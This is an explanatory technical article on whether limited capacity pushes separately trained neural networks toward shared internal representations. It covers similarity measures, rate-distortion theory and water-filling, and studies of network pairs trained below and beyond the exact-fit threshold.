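# Does compression under limited capacity force different AI systems toward shared representations?

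## Shared representations, capacity and fit: the terms of the question

A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training procedure sets by making repeated small corrections based on example data. The network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called activations, with one for each artificial neuron. This list is the layer's representation of the input. Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the activations stand for, and it starts from random parameter values, so two networks trained for the same purpose could encode the same photographs in unrelated ways.

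Researchers have compared separately trained networks since the mid-2010s and have often found their representations similar, though far from identical, as Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) recounts. A few studies also suggest convergence, meaning that similarity rises with another factor, such as network size or the amount of training data. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models are approaching a single statistical model of the world behind their data.

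A more modest explanation starts from limited capacity. A network too small to store its training data must discard most of the detail, and it should keep the structure that the details have in common. If that structure comes from the data, other small networks should keep it too. Whether they do matters in practice for AI safety, because a method for finding a concept such as truthfulness inside one model will work on another only if the other model encodes the concept in a similar way.

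### Three photographs in two networks

Suppose two networks each have a layer of only two neurons (real layers have thousands) and process the same three photographs.

| Input | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (7, 2) |
| Dog | (6, 1) | (10, 6) |
| Lorry | (6, 11) | (2, 12) |

The coordinates all differ between the two networks, and no neuron in network B matches one in network A, but the distances are identical. In both networks the cat lies 5 units from the dog, the dog 10 from the lorry, and the cat about 11.2 from the lorry. Rotating and shifting network A's triangle makes it coincide with network B's. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) treats a representation as a matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron, and counts two matrices as equivalent when a permitted transformation turns one into the other. Nearly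 all measures permit rotations and reflections, because these leave every distance unchanged.

Stretching is more contentious. If network C is network A with its first activation multiplied by ten, its activations are cat (10, 1), dog (60, 1) and lorry (60, 11). The dog's nearest neighbour is now the lorry. But if C's next layer divides that first activation by ten before using it, C produces exactly the same outputs as A. Two networks can therefore behave identically and have different representations, as Klabunde and colleagues stress.

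This freedom grows with network size. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) proves this for networks whose neurons double their output when their positive input doubles. As the layers widen, the same input–output function becomes compatible with a wider range of similarity scores, up to a maximum. So good performance on a task does not guarantee a shared representation, and when networks do share one, something other than their performance has to explain it.

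### Four measures and what each ignores

The most permissive comparison fits a linear map. It approximates each neuron of network X by a weighted sum of the neurons of network Y, and scores the share of X's variance that the best weights B explain:

R² = 1 − min over B of ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖²

Rotating, stretching or duplicating Y's neurons does not change the score, so network C counts as a perfect match for A. The score can also depend on direction, since Y may predict X better than X predicts Y. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) object to disregarding stretching, because it affects training. Gradient descent, the standard method of correcting parameters step by step, learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most.

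They also prove that a similarity measure that is unchanged by any invertible linear transformation becomes useless once a layer has as many neurons as there are test inputs. In the toy example, with three photographs and two neurons, a linear map with an offset can turn any triangle into any other, so the fit is perfect whatever the networks have learned.

Their alternative, centred kernel alignment or CKA, does not try to match neurons. ("Alignment" is a statistical term here. Many papers also write "representational alignment" for similarity, which has nothing to do with aligning AI systems with human intentions.) For each network one subtracts the average activation and computes the inner product of every pair of inputs, which gives a table of how similar the network makes them. CKA then scores how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1:

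CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA ignores rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling, so networks A and B score 1. Uneven stretching changes the score, so A and C score only about 0.49 although they compute the same function. Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that duplicated neurons also affect the score, so two layers with the same features in different numbers of copies can get a low score. Representational similarity analysis, an older method from neuroscience, correlates the entries of two such tables and has the same sensitivity.

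To calculate nearest-neighbour overlap, Huh and colleagues list the k closest other inputs to each input in each network, count the inputs that appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over all inputs. Between A and C with k = 1, the cat and the lorry keep the dog as their nearest neighbour, while the dog's changes from the cat to the lorry, so the overlap is two thirds. The measure discards most of the table, including the order within each list and every distance outside it. Huh and colleagues consider this an advantage, since it may not matter exactly how far a model places an orange from Bill Gates. With ten neighbours among 1,000 inputs, two unrelated representations overlap by about 0.01, so a score of 0.1 is ten times chance, though still far below the maximum of 1.

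Umar and Laio use a related measure in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026). They take each input's nearest neighbour in one network and check where that neighbour ranks in the other. Their score, the conditional copula entropy, is zero when closeness in one network does not help predict rank in the other, and it rises as the rank becomes more predictable. The score is useful because it can be calculated exactly for very simple networks.

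Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak join the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another through a small connecting layer, and train only that layer. The stitching penalty is the error of the joined network minus the error of the network that supplied the last layers. A penalty near zero means the last layers can use the other network's representation, and a negative penalty means that representation is better than the one it replaced.

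The penalty is unaffected by information the later layers do not use. Adding a thousand random coordinates to a representation lowers its CKA with the original, but the connecting layer drops them. However, the result holds only for the task used to measure the error. The connecting layer also has to be simple, usually linear, because otherwise it could convert any representation into any other, and a low penalty would not show that the two were similar.

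### Four things called capacity

Capacity is how much a network can store or pass on, and the word covers at least four quantities that need not move together.

Parameter count is the easiest measure of capacity to report, but it can badly mislead. Umar and Laio analyse a linear network with 200 inputs, 100 hidden neurons and one output, which has 20,100 parameters. Because its two layers together compute only a weighted sum of the inputs, the network effectively has 200 parameters for fitting data.

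Stored bits are the information about the training set that the parameters hold once training ends. A million parameters of 16 bits each can hold at most 16 million bits, or two megabytes. The important quantity for the argument from compression is capacity relative to the data, which is the number of bits a network can store divided by the information in its training set. If this ratio is below one, the network cannot keep the whole set, but it may still memorise parts of it, which means storing facts about particular examples that do not help with new ones.

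Layer width, the number of neurons in a layer, limits what a network can pass forward about its current input, regardless of what it has stored from training. Yamins and Nayebi compare a layer's width with the number of neurons the task requires it to use. By that comparison, a network with many spare parameters may have no spare neurons in a given layer.

Training time also matters, because a large network that stops training early leaves some of its capacity unused and may resemble a smaller one. Bansal and colleagues vary width, data and training time separately. This is less common than it should be, because developers usually train bigger models on more data and for longer. A rise in similarity across such models could therefore come from any of the three changes.

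### Underfitting, exact fit and double descent

A model underfits when it misses regularities in its training data because it has too little capacity or training. It interpolates when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. The interpolation threshold is the ratio of data to parameters at which the model can just barely fit every example exactly.

A straight line, which has two parameters (slope and intercept), shows what happens at the threshold and on either side of it. No line passes through a hundred noisy points, but their errors roughly cancel in the line that fits best. With two points, exactly one line passes through both, so it fits their noise exactly. If the points lie at positions 1.0 and 1.1, an error of 0.1 in one height changes the slope by 1. With one point, infinitely many lines fit, and a procedure that prefers small coefficients will pick one with a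 gentle slope. Extreme slopes occur at the threshold because the model has just enough freedom to fit the noise and none left over to choose a gentler line.

This produces double descent. As a model grows while the data stay fixed, its test error (the error on new examples) first falls, then rises as the model nears the threshold, then falls again beyond it. Adding data to a model of fixed size crosses the threshold from the other side, and over some range more data makes the model worse. In Umar and Laio's linear network, the threshold comes at 200 training examples, in line with the network's 200 effective parameters rather than its 20,100 actual ones.

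The threshold is relevant to the similarity between networks as well as to their error. Two training sets drawn separately from the same source share regularities but contain different noise, so how similar the networks trained on them are should depend a good deal on how much the noise has shaped each one.

### Five explanations and what they predict

*Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* presents the explanation from limited capacity, describing a language model in training as retaining only the information relevant to its objective. Princeton University's *I am, myself, a lossy compression* supplies the intuition. Two slightly different recordings of a song may share almost no bits in an exact format, but a code without room for every detail has to put things that work alike close together. This argument explains why a system with limited capacity must abstract, but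 not why different systems must arrive at the same abstraction.

Huh and colleagues give capacity the opposite role. If one representation is best for the usual training objectives, small networks may fall short of it in different ways, while large ones can reach it, given enough data. They add that large networks have a stronger bias towards simple fits, which would narrow the choice of representations further. The assumption that one representation is best is doubtful, because networks A and C have the same outputs and so get the same score from any objective that scores only outputs.

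Other accounts put less weight on capacity. According to the contravariance principle, each additional task rules out some solutions, so networks that face hard or numerous tasks should have few left. Shared data alone might also explain the agreement. Quanta Magazine notes that stronger models trained on one dataset may agree only because they have all become better at capturing its quirks. The inputs used for the comparison matter as well. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models and their capacity are unlikely to be the full explanation, because a representation depends on both the network and the data fed into it.

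Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, credit the training procedure. They study chains of linear layers, where almost all of the solutions with the lowest possible error have mismatched representations, for the same reason that A and C do. Stochastic gradient descent estimates each correction from a small random batch of examples. To a first approximation this adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

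average error + η × average squared size of the gradient

Here η is the step size and the gradient is the correction computed from a single example. Stretching one layer and undoing the stretch in the next doesn't change the error, but it does change the second term, which is smallest at one particular stretch. So this form of training selects one representation, up to rotation and overall scale, for networks of any depth and any sufficient width.

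Without the second term, as in an idealised descent with infinitely small steps, the networks still depend on their random starting values and no longer match. Ziyin and Chuang conclude that, in their model, capacity, simplicity and the number of tasks have nothing to do with the match. It is unsettled how much of this holds for nonlinear networks.

The table sets out what each explanation implies when one factor changes and the others stay fixed.

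| Explanation | Larger model | More data | Harder or more numerous tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited capacity forces sharing | Similarity falls as the model becomes able to store its training set | Rises, because less room remains per example | Rises while the model can still do the tasks, because less room is left for detail |
| Ample capacity lets every system reach the same optimum | Rises, then levels off | Rises, because separate samples come to imply the same optimum | Falls at a fixed size, because the optimum moves out of reach |
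| Hard or numerous tasks leave few solutions | Falls or stays level, because spare neurons allow more solutions | Rises, because each example is a further constraint | Rises |
| Shared data does the work | Rises for models trained on the same data; no rise for models trained on unrelated data | Depends on how much the training sets have in common | Little change |
| The training procedure does the work | No change once the model can do the task | Little change with amount; falls if each set has features of its own | Little change; similarity shifts when the training method does |

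Limited capacity and ample capacity could both lead networks to shared representations, because "limited" can be relative to the data and "ample" relative to the task. An image classifier may have too little storage for a hundred million photographs but plenty of room for a rule that separates cats from lorries. If both explanations hold, similarity should rise with model size while networks are too small for the task, and fall once they are large enough to store the photographs. An experiment that covers only sizes on one side of that peak would seem to confirm one explanation and refute the other. If an experiment enlarges the model and the dataset in proportion, capacity relative to the data may not change, and a rise in similarity would then be little evidence for or against the compression explanation.

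## A source coded with too few bits: what rate-distortion theory fixes and leaves free

Limited capacity can make systems alike only if it leads them all to discard the same things. For simple data sources, we can calculate whether it does using rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that goes back to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1959. The theory determines what the best possible code keeps at each level of capacity. The calculation involves no training, so the result doesn't depend on the quirks of a particular dataset or training run.

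Capacity here means rate, the number of bits a code uses per input. It is closer to layer width than to the other three quantities in the previous section. The same mathematics applies to stored bits if we treat the whole training set as a single input.

### The fewest bits for a given error

An encoder turns an input X into a code, and a decoder turns the code into a reconstruction X̂. A distortion function scores how bad each reconstruction is, and for numerical data the usual score is the squared difference between X and X̂. The rate-distortion function R(D) is the smallest number of bits per input that keeps the average distortion at or below D:

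R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all codes whose average distortion is at most D

Here I(X; X̂), the mutual information, is the number of bits by which the reconstruction reduces uncertainty about the input. *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues, 2022) also gives the inverse, the distortion-rate function, which is the smallest average error achievable with a fixed number of bits. That form suits neural networks better, because designers usually fix a network's size in advance.

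Suppose the input is a single number from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with variance σ². Before the code arrives, the decoder's uncertainty about the number is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Afterwards an error with mean square D remains. No distribution with that mean square is more uncertain than a Gaussian, so the remaining uncertainty is at most ½ log₂(2πeD). The code must therefore supply at least the difference, and a well-designed code can get by with exactly that:

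R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D) if D is below σ², and 0 otherwise

Solving for D gives D = σ²/4^R, so each extra bit cuts the error to a quarter. With no bits, the decoder can only guess the average, and the error equals the variance. R can be a fraction because an encoder can process many inputs together. Half a bit per input means 500 bits for a block of 1,000. A system that rounds each input separately needs about a quarter of a bit more per input to reach the same small error.

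### Dividing a budget among four components

Now suppose each input has four independent Gaussian components with variances 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, such as the overall brightness of a photograph and three progressively fainter details. System A divides a fixed number of bits among the four to minimize the total squared error.

Because D = σ²/4^R, a small increase in rate reduces a component's error in proportion to its remaining error. (The derivative of D with respect to R is −2 ln 2 · D, or about −1.39 D.) Each small increase should therefore go to the component with the largest remaining error. The first component's error starts at 16, so it receives all the rate until its error falls to 4, the second component's starting error. These two then share any additional rate equally until both errors reach 1, when the third component joins them.

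Wherever the budget runs out, all the components that received bits have the same remaining error, θ. The components that received none have variances of θ or less. This gives the rule known as reverse water-filling, with θ as the water level:

bits for component i = max(0, ½ log₂(σᵢ²/θ))

With 1 bit, the water level is 4 and system A allocates (1, 0, 0, 0) bits to its four components. With 3 bits, the level falls to 1 and the allocation is (2, 1, 0, 0). With 6 bits, the level is 0.25 and the allocation is (3, 2, 1, 0). The total error is 21.25 with no bits and drops to 9.25, 3.25 and 1, respectively, with these three budgets.

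The sets of components that survive are nested. A 3-bit version of system A keeps everything the 1-bit version keeps, in finer detail, and adds the second component. Capacity determines how many components a system keeps, and the data determine their order, which is what the compression explanation requires. The example also shows why tight capacity should matter, since a poor choice of component adds more error when bits are scarce. If the 1-bit system used its bit for the second component instead of the first, its error would rise by 9, almost doubling. If the 6-bit system moved its last bit from the third component to the fourth, its error would rise by only 0.56.

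Something similar happens in decisions. Arumugam, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load*, simulated an agent that chooses among three options with expected payoffs of −1, 0 and 1 and incurs a penalty for the information that guides each choice. As the penalty rose, the agent first gave up the worst option and then the middle one. At still higher penalties, this pattern broke down and the agent chose at random.

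The rate can also be limited for images, which have no such tidy list of components. In *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense*, D'Amato, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compress and reconstruct pictures of 1 to 50 black squares. A penalty in training held each network's code near a chosen rate. The researchers used 14 rates, from 50 to 5,000 nats per picture (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They estimated that recording every square's size and position takes about 511 nats for the most crowded pictures.

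The networks weren't trained to count, but a linear formula could estimate the number of squares from their codes. Its error fell smoothly as the rate rose, to an average of 1.7 squares at 5,000 nats. At low rates, the networks systematically underestimated large numbers. Information about number therefore degraded gradually, as a component does under water-filling when its share of the rate shrinks. But these results only measure how accurate the codes were, and two networks at 50 nats could be equally bad at counting while having kept different information.

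### A second system with different priorities

System B receives the same four components, but an error on the fourth counts 64 times as much. A radiologist has similar priorities, since a faint spot on a scan can matter more than everything else in the picture. Multiplying the squared error by 64 is equivalent to stretching the component by 8, so system B should apply water-filling as if the variances were 16, 4, 1 and 16. In *Price of metric universality in vector quantization is at most 0.11 bit*, Harbuzova, Ordentlich and Polyanskiy (2026) derive the rule for such weighted errors while studying how to store a language model's parameters at low precision. The error weights there come from the model's activations, because an error in a parameter does more harm in directions where the activations are large.

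One can compare the two systems by adding up the smaller of their two allocations for each component and dividing the total by the budget.

| Budget (bits per input) | System A | System B | Bits spent alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | 50% |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | (1.33, 0.33, 0, 1.33) | 56% |
| 6 | (3, 2, 1, 0) | (2.25, 1.25, 0.25, 2.25) | 62.5% |

Here a tighter budget makes the systems less alike. System A allocates no bits to the fourth component at any budget in the table, while system B always allocates as many to it as to the first. Beyond 6 bits, the systems allocate a constant 2.25 bits differently. This is a shrinking share of the total, and at 24 bits their allocations overlap by about 91%. A heavier weight on the fourth component makes the effect stronger. If system B weighted it 1,024 times as heavily, the overlap would be zero at 1 bit, 17% at 3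 bits and 39% at 6.

Different data can have the same effect as different priorities. Only the product of weight and variance enters the formula, so a system with ordinary priorities whose fourth component had 64 times the variance would divide its bits exactly as system B does. A tight bit budget therefore favours shared representations only when systems have the same source and error measure. Otherwise it can make their representations less alike, because each system must drop components that matter only to the other.

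Systems A and B have different optima at every budget, but they grow more alike as the budget increases because a large budget covers both sets of priorities. An experiment in which similarity rises with size therefore does not by itself show that large systems are reaching one common optimum.

It is hard to say in general how far real AI systems share an error measure. Two image classifiers trained on the same labels share one by construction, but a classifier and a network that reconstructs photographs do not. Even for reconstruction, there are several reasonable choices. *Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026), a tutorial, notes that squared error often fails to capture whether an image looks right or conveys the right meaning. The theory it describes also requires the reconstructions, as a group, to have nearly the same statistics as the originals.

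That requirement changes which components get bits. According to *Rate-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Gaussian Vector Sources* (2024), when the limits on both error and realism are active, every Gaussian component gets some bits, including those that ordinary water-filling would drop. Intuitively, a picture without any fine texture looks wrong even if its squared error is small. System A's choices therefore nest neatly partly because distortion is measured by squared error.

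*A Survey of Learn-to-Compute Paradigms for Rate-Distortion-Type Problems* (2026) treats several related problems as one framework with different distortion measures. One measure scores a code by how much it retains about a target to be predicted. This gives the information bottleneck, which *Learning is Forgetting* applies to language models. For agents that learn by acting, the measure can depend on reward. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues describe learners that deliberately give up an accurate model of their environment and keep only the features that affect their performance. Two such agents with different rewards would have good reason to keep different features of the same environment.

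### The same information in different codes

If two systems share a source, an error measure and a limit on bits, rate-distortion theory determines how many bits each component gets, but it leaves the form of the code open. A 3-bit code has eight codewords, each standing for one reconstruction, and there are 40,320 ways to assign them. Every assignment gives the same rate and error, provided the decoder uses the same one as the encoder. Some assignments give similar inputs similar codewords and others don't, so the optimum doesn't determine which inputs are neighbours in the code.

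Neural networks have less freedom than this because their later layers cannot look up arbitrary codewords in a list, but those layers can easily undo a rotation. *Lossy compression theory*, from the Stanford Data Compression Class, explains that rotating the data before compression and back afterwards leaves the squared error unchanged. Engineers use this freedom to simplify the compression of correlated data, such as the pixels of a photograph. They rotate the data onto its principal components, which are perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently if they are Gaussian. They then apply water-filling to the variances along those directions.

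A linear autoencoder is the simplest network that faces the same choice. It has n inputs, a hidden layer of p < n neurons, and n outputs, and it learns to reproduce its input. Each neuron only computes a weighted sum. If the matrix E holds the weights into the hidden layer and F the weights out of it, the hidden layer represents an input x as Ex and the network outputs FEx. The limit on the network is the width of the hidden layer, since each hidden neuron can carry a number of any precision.

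Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, worked out every point at which training could come to rest. If the variances along the principal components all differ, exactly one product FE has the lowest possible error. It projects the input onto the space spanned by the p components with the largest variances and discards the rest. For the four-component source, a network with two hidden neurons, both in use, could come to rest on any of six pairs of components. Only the pair with variances 16 and 4 gives a minimum. The other five give saddle points, where some small change to the weights reduces the error. Training could get stuck there in principle, although Baldi and Hornik thought this unlikely in practice.

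Only the product FE is unique. For any invertible matrix C, the weights FC and C⁻¹E give the same output as F and E, because C and its inverse cancel. Baldi and Hornik expected training to arrive at a C that looks random. They thought this explained why earlier researchers had not noticed the connection with principal components, since the work appeared to be spread evenly over the hidden neurons.

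So two autoencoders can keep identical information and represent it differently, like networks A and C in the previous section. If one has the hidden activations (x₁, x₂), the first two components of the source, and the other has (x₁, 10x₂), their CKA is only about 0.28. Someone who saw only that number might think the networks had learned different things about the data. The capacity limit does not narrow the choice between such representations, but stochastic gradient descent may, as Ziyin and Chuang proved for linear networks.

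Components of equal variance leave a further choice open. Suppose the second and third components both had variance 4 and the autoencoder still had two hidden neurons. It would keep the first component and one direction from the plane of the other two, and any direction in that plane would give the same error. (Water-filling avoids this choice by giving both components equal bits, but a layer with a fixed number of neurons cannot split a neuron between them.) Nearly equal variances cause a similar problem. In a sample of 200 examples, the measured variance of a Gaussian component is typically off by about 10%, so if the true variances were 4 and 3.9, the direction the network kept would depend largely on chance variation in the sample. Two networks trained on separate samples could then differ in which information they keep, as well as in the coordinates they use to represent it.

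Nonlinear networks have even more options. For example, they can store more features than a layer has neurons by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

Systems with different priorities could share a format using very few extra bits. Harbuzova and colleagues consider codebooks, which are fixed lists of reconstructions from which an encoder picks the best. If only one direction matters to a system, its ideal codebook places every entry along that direction, which makes the codebook useless to a system for which only a perpendicular direction matters. Nevertheless, they prove that a single codebook can serve every weighting of the directions, using at most 0.11 more bits per component than a codebook built for the weighting in question. The proof applies to long lists of Gaussian numbers and shows that such a codebook exists, but does not construct one.

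Encoding still requires the weights, so systems A and B would pick different entries from the common list for the same input. They would share a format but keep different information. The two autoencoders differ only in format. A similarity score that mixes information content with format cannot distinguish these cases.

### Human and network errors on the same pictures

Even in systems that nobody designed to be optimal codes, the pattern of errors can reveal how the system trades information against accuracy. *Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-off* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, March 2026) used this idea to compare people with 18 image-recognition networks. The human answers came from two existing collections, with about 83,000 and 85,000 trials. People and networks sorted photographs into 16 categories. Each photograph had been altered in one of twelve ways,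 including added noise, blur, reduced contrast and rotation, most of them at several strengths.

For each system and condition, the researchers counted how often it gave each answer to each true category. They then looked for a table of costs that would make the observed confusions as close as possible to those of an optimal code. In such a code, the probability of answering y when the truth is x is proportional to

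q(y) · exp(−λ · cost(x, y))

where q(y) is how often the system gives answer y overall, and λ sets how strongly the costs count. If a system often takes dogs for cats, that confusion gets a low cost. Raising λ step by step traces out a whole rate-distortion curve for the system, from careless guessing to near-perfect discrimination.

Two numbers summarise each curve. The slope is the typical number of extra bits needed to reduce the error by one unit. The curvature is the variance of the slope along the curve, which is zero for a straight line and large when the number of extra bits needed for the same reduction in error changes abruptly.

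Two networks were about as accurate as people, but their curves differed from the human one. CLIP, an OpenAI network trained to match pictures with captions, was 2.5 percentage points more accurate than people, a difference that was not statistically significant. Its curve was 1.38 times as steep as the human curve and had 1.91 times the curvature. InfoMin, a network that learned from pictures without labels, came within 0.1 percentage points of human accuracy. Its curve was 1.33 times as steep as the human curve and had 1.88 times the curvature.

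Caglar and colleagues describe modern networks in general as steeper and more brittle than people, a broader claim than their results support. Four of the networks, two of them vision transformers, beat people by 8 to 12 points and did not differ significantly from them in slope or curvature. Accuracy and curvature are closely linked, and after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, every family of networks had higher curvature than people. The finding is therefore best supported for systems of equal accuracy.

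Training data also changed the curves. Networks with the same design, ResNet-50, fell on opposite sides of the human curve depending on which altered pictures they had trained on. Those trained on a mixture of alterations were about 18 points more accurate than people and had 0.72 times the human curvature. Those trained on distorted pictures were 8 points less accurate than people and had 1.79 times the human curvature. Changing the source was enough to change the trade-off, as the example of systems A and B would suggest.

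A rate-distortion curve depends only on the source and the costs, and in each comparison people and networks saw matching pictures, so any difference between their curves must come from the inferred costs. The study therefore in effect compares error measures, which makes it a closer parallel to the example of A and B. But the method can't separate a difference in priorities, like that between A and B, from a difference in capacity, because the inferred costs reflect whatever caused the confusions, including poor eyesight or a narrow layer.

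In a companion study, *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (2026), the same researchers examined asymmetric errors, where a system mistakes one category for another more often than the reverse. Networks concentrated these errors in a few directions, while people spread them more widely. Squared error is the same for a mistake in either direction, so it could not express such a pattern.

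The rates in the study measure representations only indirectly, because they describe answers, and an answer chosen from 16 categories can carry at most 4 bits, however much information the layers behind it hold. Caglar and colleagues checked the link in 15 of the networks by comparing the inferred penalty for confusing two categories with the distance between those categories' average activations. In the layer just before the output, the typical correlation was only about 0.08. In the same layer, after they adjusted for accuracy, neither the slope nor the curvature of the curve was related to how far apart the network placed the categories on average. The area under the curve was, with a correlation of 0.41. So slope and curvature, the measures behind the contrast between people and networks, reveal little about how either represents a picture, and even two identical curves would be weak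 evidence of a shared representation.

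## Pairs of networks trained below, at and beyond exact fit

Rate-distortion theory assumes the statistics of the source are known, but a neural network has to learn them from a limited and usually noisy sample, and a large enough network can store the sample, noise included. The compression explanation therefore predicts that two networks will resemble each other while neither can fit its training data exactly, and will become less similar once both can. Umar and Laio ran the most direct test of this, training pairs of networks on both sides of the point where exact fit becomes possible (the interpolation threshold), starting with a network simple enough to solve analytically.

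### A noisy teacher and two students

The training data come from a "teacher", a fixed rule that turns 200 input numbers into one answer. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and adds random noise:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀₀x₂₀₀ + noise

The signal-to-noise ratio, S, is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the variance of the noise. At S = 5, the noiseless part of the answer has five times the variance of the noise.

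Two "students" learn the rule from examples. Each is the linear network from the first section, with 100 hidden neurons but only 200 effective parameters. Each trains on its own sample, with different inputs and noise, until its error on that sample is as low as it can go. The ratio a is the number of examples divided by the number of inputs, so the interpolation threshold is at a = 1. Above it, a student generally can't fit noisy answers exactly.

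Training starts from very small weights, and as a result every hidden neuron ends up computing a multiple of the same weighted sum. The hidden layer effectively holds one number per input, so comparing two students' hidden layers comes down to the correlation ρ between their two lists of 200 learned weights. The neighbour-based score that Umar and Laio use follows directly from it:

score = −½ ln(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ²

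Above the threshold, each learned weight is the teacher's weight plus an error due to noise. The variance of that error is, on average, the noise variance divided by a − 1. Both students share the teacher's weights but have independent errors, so their correlation is the variance of the teacher's weights divided by the total variance of the learned ones:

ρ = S / (S + 1/(a − 1)) for a above 1

Below the threshold, a sample covers only a fraction a of the directions in the 200-dimensional input space. Training never changes the weights along the other directions, which stay close to zero. The two samples leave different gaps, and this multiplies the correlation by a:

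ρ = aS / (S + 1/(1 − a)) for a below 1

| Examples | a | ρ without noise | ρ at S = 5 | ρ at S = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 400 | 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

At S = 5, the correlation rises to about 0.42 at 142 examples, falls to zero at 200, and then rises towards 1. It falls because, with 200 examples, the inputs barely vary along some directions, and fitting the noise along those directions takes enormous weights, just as a line through two nearby points can have an extreme slope. Each student's weights reflect its own noise, so the two sets of weights are uncorrelated.

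### What the noiseless case shows

The collapse doesn't occur without noise. Students trained on 400 or 2,000 noiseless examples fit every example exactly, and the two students agree completely, so their agreement can't come from a failure to fit the data. When there is noise, an imperfect fit is a sign that the student is averaging the noise away, and this averaging makes the students agree.

This weakens the version of the compression explanation in which networks must discard information, but not the version in which they only have to fit many examples with few weights. A student that reproduces 2,000 noiseless answers from 200 weights has compressed those answers without having to discard anything. The first version therefore fits the results in the noisy columns but not those in the noiseless one. To reach the same solution, the students need more examples than free weights, so that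 the data leave only one.

Spare capacity also explains less of the students' disagreement below the threshold than it seems to. Two students trained on the same 100 examples would learn nearly the same weights, including the noise, and agree almost perfectly. The students in the table disagree because each is missing a different half of the directions and has different noise in the other half. With only 20 examples each, their training data have very little in common.

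The number of hidden neurons doesn't appear in either formula, so a student with 10,000 hidden neurons would behave like one with 100. The result therefore covers growth in the data but not in the model. The inputs also have the same variance in every direction, unlike the four-component source in the previous section, so the theorem doesn't address whether limited capacity makes two networks keep the same components.

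The proof assumes that both samples vary along the same principal directions, which real samples don't. This matters little, because for Gaussian inputs, averaging over two fully independent samples gives the same formula. The one-number structure of the hidden layer matters more, and it depends on the small starting weights. The formula holds in the limit of large numbers of inputs and examples, but simulations with 200 inputs, averaged over 50 runs, match it well.

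The score is roughly ρ⁴/4 when the correlation ρ is weak, so a correlation of 0.36 scores only 0.004, while a correlation of 0.83 scores 0.25. A plot of the score therefore makes students below the threshold look almost unrelated even though they are correlated.

### Similarity and test error

Similarity and test error both change sharply at the threshold, but Umar and Laio show that students can be more alike without having a lower test error. If the noise has variance 1, the expected squared error on a new example is a/(a − 1) above the threshold and S(1 − a) + 1/(1 − a) below it. With 400 examples, the correlation between students is 0.50 at S = 1 and 0.83 at S = 5, but the error is 2 in both cases. With 20 examples, students are again more alike at S = 5 than at S = 1, but their error is 5.6 compared with 2.0.

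Part of this separation comes from the choice of units. The comparison strengthens the signal while keeping the noise fixed, so a student has more to get wrong. If the error were divided by the signal's variance, a higher S would mean both lower error and greater similarity. A smaller separation remains whatever the units. When S = 5, the error below the threshold is lowest at about 111 examples, but similarity keeps rising until 142, when the error has risen from 4.5 to 4.9.

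In the linear model, the hidden layer and the output carry the same number, so two students' hidden layers agree exactly as much as their answers do. We need nonlinear networks to find pairs that give the same answers from different representations.

### Nonlinear students and real pictures

Umar and Laio repeated the experiment with ReLU neurons, which output zero when their total input is negative and pass it on unchanged otherwise. These networks had 20 hidden neurons and 4,000 weights in the first layer. Similarity again reached a sharp minimum near the threshold, now at about 4,000 examples, but it stayed above zero, so the networks still had something in common. On both sides of the threshold, similarity was higher for stronger signals. These results come from simulation. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, notes that the threshold has been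 treated exactly for linear and a few related models, but that a full theory for nonlinear deep networks is still missing.

Networks with a nonlinear hidden layer can also fit unlimited, noiseless data exactly and still have different hidden representations. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (2026) studies a ReLU student network trained to copy a linear teacher. Two neurons are enough to copy the teacher, because any number equals its positive part minus its negative part. A wider student has a continuum of other exact solutions. For the rule x₁ + x₂, for instance, one network might use two neurons that respond to the sum, and another might use two for x₁ and two for x₂. Both give the same outputs, but only the second network distinguishes the input (1, 0) from (0, 1) in its hidden layer. Which solution a network reaches therefore depends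 on how it is trained. Stochastic gradient descent from tiny weights favours a narrow region around the two-neuron kind of solution, and the solution it reaches depends on the starting weights.

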